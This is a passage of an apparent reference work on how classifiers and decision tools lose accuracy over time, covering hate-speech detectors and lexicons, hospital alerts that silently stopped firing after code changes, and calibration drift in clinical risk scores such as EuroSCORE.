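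But F1 depends on the share of hateful comments, which the paper doesn't list by year. That share can be estimated from the results for FLAN-T5-small, one of the weakest models. It scored zero on hateful comments every year, apparently because it labeled every comment harmless. Such a model finds all the harmless comments, and its precision equals their share of the sample, *q*, so its F1 on harmless comments is 2*q* / (1 + *q*). FLAN-T5-small scored 0.671 in 2017, which gives a *q* of about 50%, and 0.828 in 2022, which gives about 71%. Hateful comments therefore fell from about half of the sample to about 29%.

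Once the share is known, a model's two F1 scores for a year determine its coverage and false-positive rate. These are the approximate results for GPT-4o:

| Year | Hateful share | F1 on hateful comments | Coverage | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 88% | 36% |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 87% | 36% |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 81% | 34% |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 85% | 37% |
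| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 81% | 36% |

GPT-4o caught about the same share of hateful comments in 2022 as in 2017. If both of its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63, so the changing mix of hateful and harmless comments explains roughly four-fifths of the drop. The rest comes from a higher false-positive rate, which may be due to chance. The 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 comments, about 60 of them harmless, so that year's false-positive rate has a typical random error of six percentage points.

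The paper's example of a declining model is mT0-large, whose F1 on hateful comments fell from 0.50 to 0.38. By the same calculation, however, its performance hardly changed between 2017 and 2022. Its coverage rose from 48% to 49%, and its false-positive rate rose from 43% to 44%.

The test in *Hatevolution* is also poorly suited to measuring decay, because researchers have to test a classifier on posts written after its training data to see whether it goes out of date. Every model with a known cutoff had training data from 2021 or later, and GPT-4o's ran to October 2023, after the last comment in the test.

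*ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian posts, also tested a classifier on older posts. The classifier, trained on recent data, had a macro F1 above 88 out of 100 on posts from 2020 to 2022, but only in the mid-50s to mid-60s on posts from 2013 to 2015. Training on all the years together gave steadier results. This suggests that a classifier can do badly on language from before its training period as well as after it, though a change in the share of hateful posts could also have affected the yearly F1 scores.

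The comments in *Hatevolution* are also poorly suited to studying changes in English insults. They come from a Singapore-focused dataset described in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023). Haber's team filtered out English, and 81% of the comments it labelled were in Indonesian. The English version is a machine translation, which may replace slang specific to a given year with standard English. The labels mark any "online attack", and 71% of the attacks targeted individuals while only 9% targeted social groups, so the model results mostly concern personal insults.

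### Sentences with a new word

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* tested new vocabulary more directly. It used 341 pairs of sentences from Reddit. In each pair, the second sentence, *s₂*, was the same as the first, *s₁*, except that a recent word such as "doomscrolling" replaced one of the original words. Three people labelled the sentences as hateful or not. Because the replacement was supposed to preserve the meaning, a good model should give both sentences the same label. The paper counts how often a model doesn't:

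label flip rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*ŷ*(*s₁*) ≠ *ŷ*(*s₂*)]

Here *ŷ* is the model's label, *N* is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match.

GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the pairs, or about 32 of them. Six of the 20 models changed theirs for more than 10%. Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment seems, changed its label for 2.9% and had the best macro F1, at 0.71. A low rate of label changes means little without a good F1, because a model that gives every sentence the same label would have a rate of zero.

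These results show that changing one word can change a model's answer, but not that the answer changed because the word was new. Testing that would require a second set of pairs in which a familiar synonym replaced the original word. A flip can also correct a mistake. Many of the new words are harmless terms such as "long covid", so the test provides little evidence about whether models recognise new slurs. Existing words with new meanings, which cause the most trouble for a blocklist, led to slightly fewer flips on average than newly coined words.

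### Do old benchmarks still rank models correctly?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, so it can go out of date just as a word list can. *Hatevolution* compared its two experiments with four older hate-speech benchmarks. For each pairing of an experiment with a benchmark, it ranked the models on both and calculated Spearman's correlation, which is +1 if the rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

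The paper reports correlations between −0.28 and −0.15 for the yearly comments, and between −0.31 and +0.19 for the new words. It concludes that older benchmarks do not reliably predict performance on changing language. Even the reported numbers do not support so strong a conclusion, because all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. The interval for HateCheck, a benchmark from 2021, runs from −0.59 to +0.13, so a weak positive relationship is possible.

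The reported correlations for the yearly comments also don't match the scores printed in the paper. Ranking the 20 models by those scores gives correlations of +0.66 to +0.75 between the old benchmarks and the comments. For HateCheck, the correlation is +0.70, with a 90% interval of about +0.44 to +0.85. Models that did well on the old benchmarks therefore tended to do well on the comments too.

One exception was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, which came first on HateCheck with a macro F1 of 0.95 but only ninth on the yearly comments, with 0.59. Its developers had trained it on examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions. An old benchmark can separate good models from bad ones and still overstate how well a particular model will work on other data.

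### What newer models score

Newer models score close to the maximum on HateCheck. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers on its 3,728 cases (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases they caught and the share of harmless cases they let through, was between 0.953 and 0.966.

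Those averages don't show a gap that other researchers had reported in 2021. HateCheck repeats many sentences with only the target group changed. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek's model missed them 4.4 points more often. The models often explained that a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" expressed personal dislike of one individual. Telling them that the definition of hate speech covers sex didn't close the gap. Davidson's human labellers similarly treated sexist words mostly as offensive and racist ones mostly as hateful in 2017. Newer models still have this weakness, so it isn't a result of decay over time.

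High benchmark scores don't guarantee good results on ordinary posts, where hate speech is rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. Suppose a model catches 96% of hateful tweets and correctly passes 96% of the others. In a million tweets, it would catch about 2,800 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 39,900 others, so only about 7% of its flags would be right.

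The actual tests had a similar result. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate speech only by flagging a very large number of harmless tweets. Perspective API, the best of the older, specially trained classifiers, did not achieve both high precision and high coverage at any setting. Its false alarms were mainly offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group, the same confusion that Davidson's team found with a word list.

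But the older classifiers were good at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If human moderators reviewed only those top-scoring tweets, about one in 22 would be hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using classifiers to choose which posts people check first.

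### A word list that updates itself

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* tries to keep a lexicon current by searching for words that people use in the same way as known slurs. The researchers combined six lexicons, then removed duplicates and words that are usually harmless, such as "India", which Hatebase listed as a slur. This left 749 words.

The software then represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers. It proposed any word whose embedding had a similarity of at least 0.75 to that of a listed word, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The largest updated list had 1,433 words.

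People still had to check the proposals and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. Unchecked errors could multiply. The researchers removed "India" from the starting list because it would have led the software to propose the names of other countries. The method only adds words, and the researchers leave the removal of old ones to future work.

The researchers say that changing language makes such updates necessary, and cite a drop in the accuracy of Davidson's models from 90% to 76% on a "newer" dataset. But the newer tweets are from 2016 and 2017, and Davidson's team had published its paper by March 2017. The newer dataset also counts all abusive posts as hate speech, which Davidson's does not. The drop shows that a classifier can do worse on another team's data, but it isn't evidence that classifiers lose accuracy as language changes.

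The updated words improved some classifiers but made some larger models worse. A random forest, which is a simple classifier, rose from 79% accuracy with the original list to 85% with the updated one, while BERT-HateXplain's score on Davidson's tweets fell from 89% to 83%. The random forest's result also comes from tweets written in 2016 and 2017. To test whether updates help a list keep pace with language, the researchers would have to update it with posts from one year and measure its coverage in the next.

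The system was run on 76,378 posts from 2021 and 2022, but its coverage there is unknown because the posts were unlabelled. One of its apparent successes was flagging "typical sigma behavior" because "sigma" was one of the new words, though many readers would call that a false positive. It missed a post that called someone a xenophobe and a halfwit because neither word was on the list.

### Hatebase and Perspective API

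The operators of Hatebase, one of the most widely used resources in this research, announced that they had retired it in 2022, deleted its user data and withdrawn support for the interface that let other software use the list. People can still browse the website as an archive. Franzese and colleagues included Hatebase entries in their pool of nine lexicons in 2026, which makes sense for a study of how words change. But a platform that still blocks words from an old copy would have to find new slurs itself.

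Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and says that Google won't help users move to a replacement. Any publisher that filters comments with the API needs another system by then.

The closure also affects research, and in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from it for the tools researchers use to measure language and evaluate models. Comparisons across years were already difficult because Google updated the model behind the service. *Hatevolution* cites earlier work showing that the same text could get a different score after an update. Anyone can still download the 2002 version of SpamAssassin and run it on new mail. After December, outside researchers won't be able to run Perspective API on new text, even though it outperformed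 GPT-4o on sentences with new words.

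## Hospital alerts that stopped firing after a code change

Hospital alerts can lose coverage even though nobody tries to evade them. *Clinical decision support* is software that checks a patient's record and advises the staff, often through an alert that appears when the record meets preset conditions. An alert may warn, for example, that two drugs interact or that a child is due for a blood test. The software identifies the right patients by codes for drugs, tests and diagnoses, and the people who change those codes often work separately from those who write the alerts.

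Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016), which investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had built its own outpatient record system, so the researchers could read the source code and question the developers, which is harder at a hospital that buys its software.

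### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heart rhythms. It commonly makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive, so the hospital had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested within the past year. The alert's rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40.

In November 2009, the code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. It couldn't recognise patients who started the drug after the change, but it only applied after a year on the drug, so the mistake had no visible effect until late 2010. After that, the alert's *firing rate* (how often it fired) fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code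 reached one year without triggering the alert.

A simple model illustrates the pace. Suppose that each year 40% of long-term patients stop taking amiodarone and the same number reach the one-year mark, and that a working alert would fire 28 times a day, roughly the average that the team's estimate implies.

| Time since the code change | Long-term patients the alert recognises | Alerts per day |
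|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 28 |
| 2 years | 60% | 17 |
| 3 years | 36% | 10 |
| 3 years and 3 months | 32% | 9 |

During the second year, the number of alerts per day falls by about one each month. That is easy to overlook, especially since far fewer alerts fire at weekends than on weekdays.

The hospital discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when Adam Wright was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of products and chose the amiodarone alert as an example. The alert failed to fire for several test patients who had been on the drug for more than a year and had never had a thyroid test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, and the firing rate jumped.

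### Estimating the missing alerts

To estimate how many alerts the fault had suppressed, the team first set aside the days when the alert was faulty. It then fitted a linear model to the remaining days:

expected alerts on a day = *a* + *b* × date + *c* × weekend

Here "weekend" is 1 on a Saturday or Sunday and 0 on other days. The date term accounts for the general growth in alerts over the years. The team used this model to predict the number of alerts for each day of the faulty period. The predictions totaled 33,293, but the alert had fired only 23,519 times, so 9,774 alerts were missing, or 29% of the expected number.

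The fault became worse than the average suggests. If no alerts were missing in the first year, all 9,774 missing alerts fell in the last 27 of the 39 months. If the expected alerts were also spread evenly over time, the rule missed about 42% of them in those 27 months. The simple model in the table gives a similar overall shortfall of 28%, though other patterns of patient turnover could produce the same total.

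The estimate assumes that the number of alerts would otherwise have followed a straight line for more than three years. If doctors had begun to prescribe much more or less amiodarone during that time, the true number of missing alerts would be different.

The 9,774 missing alerts affected fewer than 9,774 patients, because the same reminder can fire many times for one person. Wright and colleagues didn't calculate the number of patients but thought it was still large.

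### An accidental edit and two floods of alerts

After the demonstration, the team graphed the firing rate of each of the system's 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stood out. Massachusetts law requires doctors to test children for lead regularly. The alert slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed just as abruptly in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had kept working.

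Staff were supposed to record every edit in a separate database, but it listed no change to this rule since 2006. A little-known automatic log showed several edits, but a software fault made it impossible to work out their dates or order. The team found the cause by comparing copies of the rule from old backup tapes. Someone had added two conditions, one about the child's sex and one about smoking, without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false, so the alert couldn't fire.

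The team suspects that an engineer meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake. Someone later removed the extra conditions, again without recording the change. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts. As with amiodarone, the number of patients affected was probably much lower, because the alert appeared again whenever a new user opened a child's chart. The fault came from an edit to the rule rather than from decay, but it was equally hard to notice.

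The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. One began with a software upgrade that included some cleanup of the reminder code. The developers expected no change in the alerts, but the system began to suggest mammograms, cervical smears and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other, the aspirin alert fired for all heart patients after an outside drug-classification service failed. Despite the early complaints, the hospital took 19 days to find and fix the cause.

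| Fault | Duration | Expected alerts | Actual alerts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code for amiodarone | 39 months | 33,293 | 23,519 | −9,774 |
| Accidental edit of the lead alert | 850 days | – | – | −176,708 |
| Software upgrade, all alerts | A few days | 380,835 | 1,240,017 | +859,182 |
| Failed drug classification, aspirin alert | 19 days | 24,751 | 94,343 | +69,592 |

### Why silent failures go unreported

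A doctor who sees no thyroid reminder has no reason to suspect a fault, because a working alert also doesn't appear when the patient has had a recent test. An alert that fires wrongly, such as a mammogram reminder for a baby boy, is easier to notice.

In their later collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 American healthcare sites, Wright and colleagues describe a hospital that used an outside service to judge whether a requested scan was appropriate. A connection failed, so the hospital received no results for four days, and the alerts dropped from more than 1,000 a day to none. Nobody complained, and the hospital learned of the fault only because software was monitoring how often the alerts fired. At another site, a staff member had to turn on the flu-vaccine reminder by hand each year. In two separate years that person was on leave, and the reminder never appeared.

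Of the 68 malfunctions, 33 made an alert fire when it shouldn't have, and 18 stopped an alert from firing when it should have. Most of the rest made an alert show the wrong text or suggest the wrong action. Users reported 37 of the 68, and reviews of firing data revealed 17.

These numbers probably understate the share of silent failures. Suppose a group of hospitals has 40 failures of each kind, and staff notice 30 of the noisy ones but only 10 of the silent ones. A researcher who counts the known cases will conclude that noisy failures are three times as common.

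Many of the alerts had never worked properly. Only 31 of the 68 malfunctions began after the hospital put the alert into use, so later changes can explain fewer than half of them. Ten happened because someone introduced a new code or term and nobody updated the rule, as with amiodarone.

Even when staff notice a fault, others may not hear about it. At the Boston hospital, the people who used the alerts often knew about malfunctions that surprised its safety leaders and software developers.

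### A survey of 29 medical information officers

Wright and colleagues in Boston found only two published reports of similar failures, both more than 20 years old. To see whether other hospitals had the same problems, they emailed a survey to a professional association for chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software, and received 29 replies.

Of the 29 officers, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 said malfunctions happened at least once a year. Software upgrades had contributed to malfunctions at 18 sites, as did changes to codes or data fields. The officers usually learned of malfunctions from user reports, which 24 mentioned, while nine mentioned ongoing testing and six mentioned reviews of how the alerts performed. None was totally confident that their organisation could prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached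 users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

The survey can't show how common malfunctions are across American hospitals. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. The survey also couldn't count faults that nobody had found, so an officer whose hospital had an undiscovered problem like the one in Boston could honestly have answered "never". Two of the answers also overlapped, so an officer with five malfunctions a year could choose either "4 or more" or "1–6".

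The replies suggest that the problem wasn't limited to one system built in-house. The team looked up the employers of 50 recent contributors to the association's mailing list, and 49 of them used commercial software.

### Eye drops, nasal sprays and injections

An alert can also fail because its list doesn't distinguish drugs by how patients take them. The 2022 case series by Wright and colleagues contains nine such malfunctions, including the stop-smoking alert that didn't fire for patients who used varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. One of the researchers found that fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking the hospital's lists.

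Several organisations had a similar problem with beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for heart disease. An alert suggested one of these drugs for heart patients who weren't taking any. The lists of beta-blockers included timolol, which is also used in eye drops for glaucoma, so the alert didn't fire for heart patients who used the drops.

In another case, an alert for duplicate drugs did not fire if the patient took the two drugs by different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but the alert also missed patients who received one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection, which is likely to be inappropriate.

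The same kind of mistake can also cause unnecessary alerts, which were easier to find than missing ones because staff can only comment on alerts that appear. Transplant patients who take cyclosporine need regular blood tests, but people who use it as an eye drop don't. An alert for the tests appeared for eye-drop users anyway, and staff dismissed it with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" The organisation found the fault through these comments. Other comments revealed two more unnecessary alerts, one about antibiotic eye drops and one about anaesthetics for the skin.

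The varenicline list became incomplete when a new product came onto the market, whereas the beta-blocker lists were probably wrong from the start. Early mistakes seem to be common in lists of medical codes. In *The Fault in Our Sets*, Zahn, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) audited drug lists from three sources and found errors in half of them, mostly omissions. They also classified individual errors in code lists and found that 42% were missing codes, 14% were codes that didn't belong, and 40% came from misunderstandings of what the list was for. Of these errors, 72% dated from the list's creation, so at most 28% could be due to later changes.

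The 2022 case series advises developers to prevent route-related faults by specifying the route of administration even for a drug that currently has only one. A program could also notify developers when a new form of a listed drug enters the hospital's database.

### Wrong drug codes at the Department of Veterans Affairs

A larger failure occurred at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, while it was replacing its old record system with one from the software company Oracle. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) reports that a coding error had sent inaccurate medication and allergy information from sites with the new system to sites with the old one.

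Staff found the problem on 31 March 2023, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication. They noticed an incorrect medication order when a site with the old system was prescribing a drug for a patient who had received care at a site with the new one. The new system had been sending the wrong identification codes for drugs. Days later, the department told its patient safety managers that checks for drug interactions, duplicate orders and allergies weren't working as expected.

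Oracle fixed the software in April 2023, but only for prescriptions from then on. The Hospitalist reports that incorrect codes from as far back as October 2020 remained in the department's central database.

In Boston, the rule failed because it was out of date, although the patients' records were correct. At the VA, even an up-to-date rule could fail if the patient's record contained the wrong code. Both problems went on for more than two years, and staff discovered them by accident during other work.

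### Recent cases of noisy alerts

Most of the failures that hospitals described in 2025 and 2026 involved too many alerts. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) examines an alert that fired 1,866 times in five days. Staff dismissed it 91% of the time and complained about the disruption, and the organisation removed it within ten days. Several committees had helped develop it, and the organisation already had advanced tools for analysing the alert's performance.

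*The Burden of a Highly Targeted Alert*, from a 2025 journal issue on failed decision support, describes how a measure of interruption helped identify an ineffective alert for removal. In the same issue, *Challenges to reduce alert burden using current decision support infrastructure*, by Colicchio, El Halta and colleagues, discusses how hard it is to reduce interruptions in two commercial record systems.

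Checking an alert closely can reveal faults that complaints alone might miss. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in a single alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Most came from errors in design or construction. The researchers found the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and reviews of patients' records. Few ordinary alerts are likely to be checked this closely.

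At the Mayo Clinic, a change in hospital practice affected an alert even though the alert's rule had stayed the same. The alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match an infection. Staff began to dismiss it much more often in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it.

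The Mayo team found this alert by ranking about 1,500 alerts by how often staff dismissed them. An alert that had stopped firing would have been at the bottom of that ranking. The team also looked for rates that at least doubled or halved within six months, but that test could also miss a slow decline. In the simple model of the amiodarone alert, the firing rate never falls by more than a quarter in six months.

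Some hospitals also define an alert's success in a way that can hide its loss of coverage. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), based on interviews with hospital staff, reports that the information systems department considered an alert successful if it followed its internal logic and displayed accurate information, regardless of its effect on patients. The amiodarone alert would have met that standard from 2009 to 2013, because it followed its rule for every patient with code 40. The interviews also suggest that the hospital rarely changed or retired alerts.

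### What is known about harm to patients

Very little evidence connects these failures to injuries. The Boston study estimated how many alerts were missing but not how many patients became ill as a result. Wright and colleagues considered sorting their 68 cases by clinical impact but had too little information. A 2024 review found 28 articles about 130 malfunctions, and the articles described the potential impact on care for only 29 of the malfunctions (22%).

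Missing a thyroid test can matter. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* followed 1,306 patients who had started long-term treatment with amiodarone. Over 18 months, 17.3% had no recorded thyroid test, although guidelines recommend one every six months. Of those tested, 18.1% developed an underactive thyroid and 7.3% an overactive one.

Rørth, Westergaard and colleagues found in *Amiodarone‐related thyroid dysfunction and associated outcomes in patients with heart failure* that thyroid problems were associated with a 30% higher risk of death or hospital admission for heart failure within a year. This doesn't show that earlier tests would have prevented those outcomes, because the patients who developed thyroid problems may have differed in other ways.

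As a rough illustration using the Australian figures, suppose a broken alert affects 1,000 patients. Doctors would probably test most of them anyway, but if 17.3% went untested and a quarter of those developed thyroid disease, about 43 patients would have a condition that nobody had checked for. The true number could be lower, because doctors are more likely to test people with symptoms. A working alert also wouldn't have caught all of these cases, since doctors sometimes ignore alerts.

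The harm from the lead alert's failure is equally uncertain. Doctors still received reminders when children were one and three years old, so some children who missed the test at two may have been tested a year later. Even those children could have had a year of lead exposure that a timely test would have revealed.

Better reporting might help fill the gap. In August 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI asked health systems to report errors and malfunctions in clinical AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). But reporting depends on someone noticing the fault. The Boston hospital couldn't have reported its amiodarone problem before February 2013, because the people responsible for the alert didn't yet know about it.

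## Clinical risk scores and guidelines that go out of date

A clinical risk score can mislead doctors even when its codes are correct and its software works as designed. The score uses a fixed list of risk factors, with fixed weights that reflect the patients and treatments of the years when researchers built it. When treatment improves, the same combination of factors no longer carries the same risk. Written guidelines also go out of date as new trials appear. Nobody is trying to evade these scores and guidelines, so they become outdated only because patients, treatments and evidence change.

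### What calibration measures

A score is well *calibrated* if its predicted risks match the observed rates. Suppose a heart-surgery score predicts 6 deaths in 100 operations and 3 patients die. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.5, so the score predicted twice as many deaths as occurred. *Calibration drift* is a growing gap between the predicted and observed rates.

Such a score may still rank patients well. In this example, the true risk in each group is half the predicted one.

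| Group | Operations | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Medium risk | 30 | 6% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| High risk | 20 | 16% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| All | 100 | 6% | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Researchers call the ability to rank patients by risk *discrimination* and usually measure it with the c-statistic. The c-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the c-statistic would be 0.73 if the predictions were right, and it is 0.72 when they are twice as high as they should be. A hospital that checked only the c-statistic would see almost no sign of the error.

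The error matters when doctors act on the predicted risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, this fixed threshold will produce false positives, and many patients will have unnecessary biopsies.

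### EuroSCORE from 2001 to 2011

EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. According to EuroSCORE's own history of the project, its founders collected data on about 20,000 patients at 128 hospitals in eight European countries. They recorded 97 risk factors for each patient and published a simple points score in 1999. A more precise version followed in 2003:

predicted risk = exp(*z*) / (1 + exp(*z*)), where *z* = *β*₀ + Σ *βᵢXᵢ*

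For most factors, *Xᵢ* is 1 if the patient has the factor and 0 otherwise, and *βᵢ* is the factor's weight. For age, *Xᵢ* is 1 for patients under 60 and rises by one for each year after that. The constant *β*₀ sets the baseline risk.

The formula shows how a score's predicted risks can become inaccurate while its ranking of patients still holds. If surgery becomes safer for everyone, most of the error is in *β*₀. Lowering *β*₀ by 0.72 would turn predicted risks of 2%, 6% and 16% into about 1%, 3% and 8%. Every patient's *z* would fall by the same amount, so their ranking would not change.

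The main evidence of drift comes from Hickey and colleagues' study of 317,292 heart operations performed in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Operations that were coronary bypass only | 67.5% | 51.2% |

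The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37 over ten years, so patients with a given predicted risk were dying about half as often at the end as at the start. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

The score already predicted too many deaths in 2001, so not all of the final error arose during the study. Some of it may have come from earlier improvements in surgery, or from differences between British hospitals and those that supplied the original data.

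The average predicted death rate rose because the patients got older and a smaller share had a bypass operation alone, while the actual death rate fell as anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The researchers suggested that these improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. The score could not adjust for the falling baseline risk.

Correcting *β*₀ alone wouldn't have been enough, because the effects of some risk factors had also changed. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found that some factors, such as the urgency of the operation, had fairly stable effects. Others came to carry less risk than a fixed model assumed, including poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber and surgery on the aorta in the chest. They recommended refitting the model periodically or using a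 dynamic model, which combines recent and older data and adjusts its weights smoothly.

The drift also appears within age groups, so an ageing patient population can't explain all of it. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a complete national series of operations from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 70 to 79, the average EuroSCORE prediction rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while the death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Among those aged 80 or over, the prediction rose from 14.2% to 15.0% while the death rate fell from 8.9% to 4.4%.

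### How a score can contribute to its own drift

Using a score can change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors give extra care to patients with high predicted risks and this saves some of them, the predictions will look too high. Van Calster and colleagues add that staff may also record risk factors more carefully once a score depends on them. A patient whose lung disease would once have gone unrecorded then gets a higher predicted risk without being any sicker. Better recording could therefore explain some of the rise in EuroSCORE's average prediction.

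EuroSCORE's history credits better measurement of results with helping to cut risk-adjusted deaths by more than half, and reports the largest improvements in the countries and hospitals with the most robust monitoring. This explanation is plausible, though hospitals that monitor their results closely may also have more money or better staff. If it is right, surgeons were improving their care as the score's designers hoped, not evading the score.

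An outdated score can also hide poor care. Suppose a hospital with a typical mix of patients had a death rate of 5% at the end of the British study. EuroSCORE would have predicted 7.6%, so the hospital would seem to have a third fewer deaths than expected. But its death rate would have been nearly 80% above the average of 2.8%. A regulator who investigated only hospitals with more deaths than predicted would have missed it.

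### EuroSCORE II and its planned successor

EuroSCORE II, which came out in 2012 and was based on more than 22,000 patients from around the world, has started to show the same problem. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. It ranked patients well but overestimated their risk.

For some patients, however, the new version predicts too few deaths. *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery*, published in August 2026, examined patients who had already had heart surgery. EuroSCORE II ranked them well by risk, with a c-statistic of 0.80, but 46% more of them died than it predicted. Among those with a predicted risk of 10% to 20%, deaths were about twice the predicted number. Lowering every prediction to match the Dutch average would make the predictions for these patients worse.

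One remedy is to keep the list of risk factors and recalculate the weights. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality* (2026) did this with 45,016 Dutch bypass operations, then tested the result on 16,374 operations in Sweden. The refitted model was better calibrated than the original and ranked patients better. But the comparison favours the new model because it was fitted to deaths within 120 days of surgery, while EuroSCORE II predicts deaths in hospital. Even an up-to-date hospital score would not cover deaths at home two months after surgery.

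The EuroSCORE project acknowledges on its website that the score "is subject to calibration drift." Twelve years after the data for EuroSCORE II were collected, it asked hospitals for data to build a third version. The home page still lists that version as in development, but a July 2026 review, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, describes it as recently developed.

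### Seven models of kidney injury

EuroSCORE is a single model, so its history can't show whether another type of model would have lasted longer. Davis and colleagues tested this in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay, then tested each model on each of the next nine years.

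Some of the models used regression, which gives each risk factor a weight, as EuroSCORE does. Others used machine learning, including a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, and a neural network, which can learn complicated combinations of factors.

All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with c-statistics of roughly 0.75, but they came to overpredict risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have overestimated the final rate by about 24%. The actual error could have been larger, because the patient population also grew older and more patients had a history of cancer or diabetes.

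Overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Those two also remained accurate over a wider range of predicted risks, and therefore for more patients.

The study found that the growing overprediction was strongly linked to the falling rate of kidney injury. The differences between types of model coincided with changes in the relationship between risk factors and kidney injury. This changing relationship is a change in p(y|X), in the terms used at the start of this reference, because patients with the same recorded features now had a different risk.

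In a thesis on the same data, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) added models that predicted death within 30 days of admission. Among these models, one form of regression that penalises large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. Davis still concluded that regression models generally need more frequent checks than machine-learning models.

Later evidence doesn't consistently favour machine learning. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a November 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions that measured the calibration slope on later patients. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out correctly. As *Perioperative risk scores* explains, a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, so a model might predict a risk near 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%. Regression kept a slope of about 1, while the random forests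 and another tree-based method had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93.

These findings are compatible because the slope measures the spread of the predictions, while the overprediction in the kidney study concerns their average. A model can have a perfect slope and still predict twice as many deaths as occur. The amount of training data and how the patients change probably also affect which model stays accurate longer, so a hospital can't rely on the type of model to protect it from drift.

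### Newer clinical models

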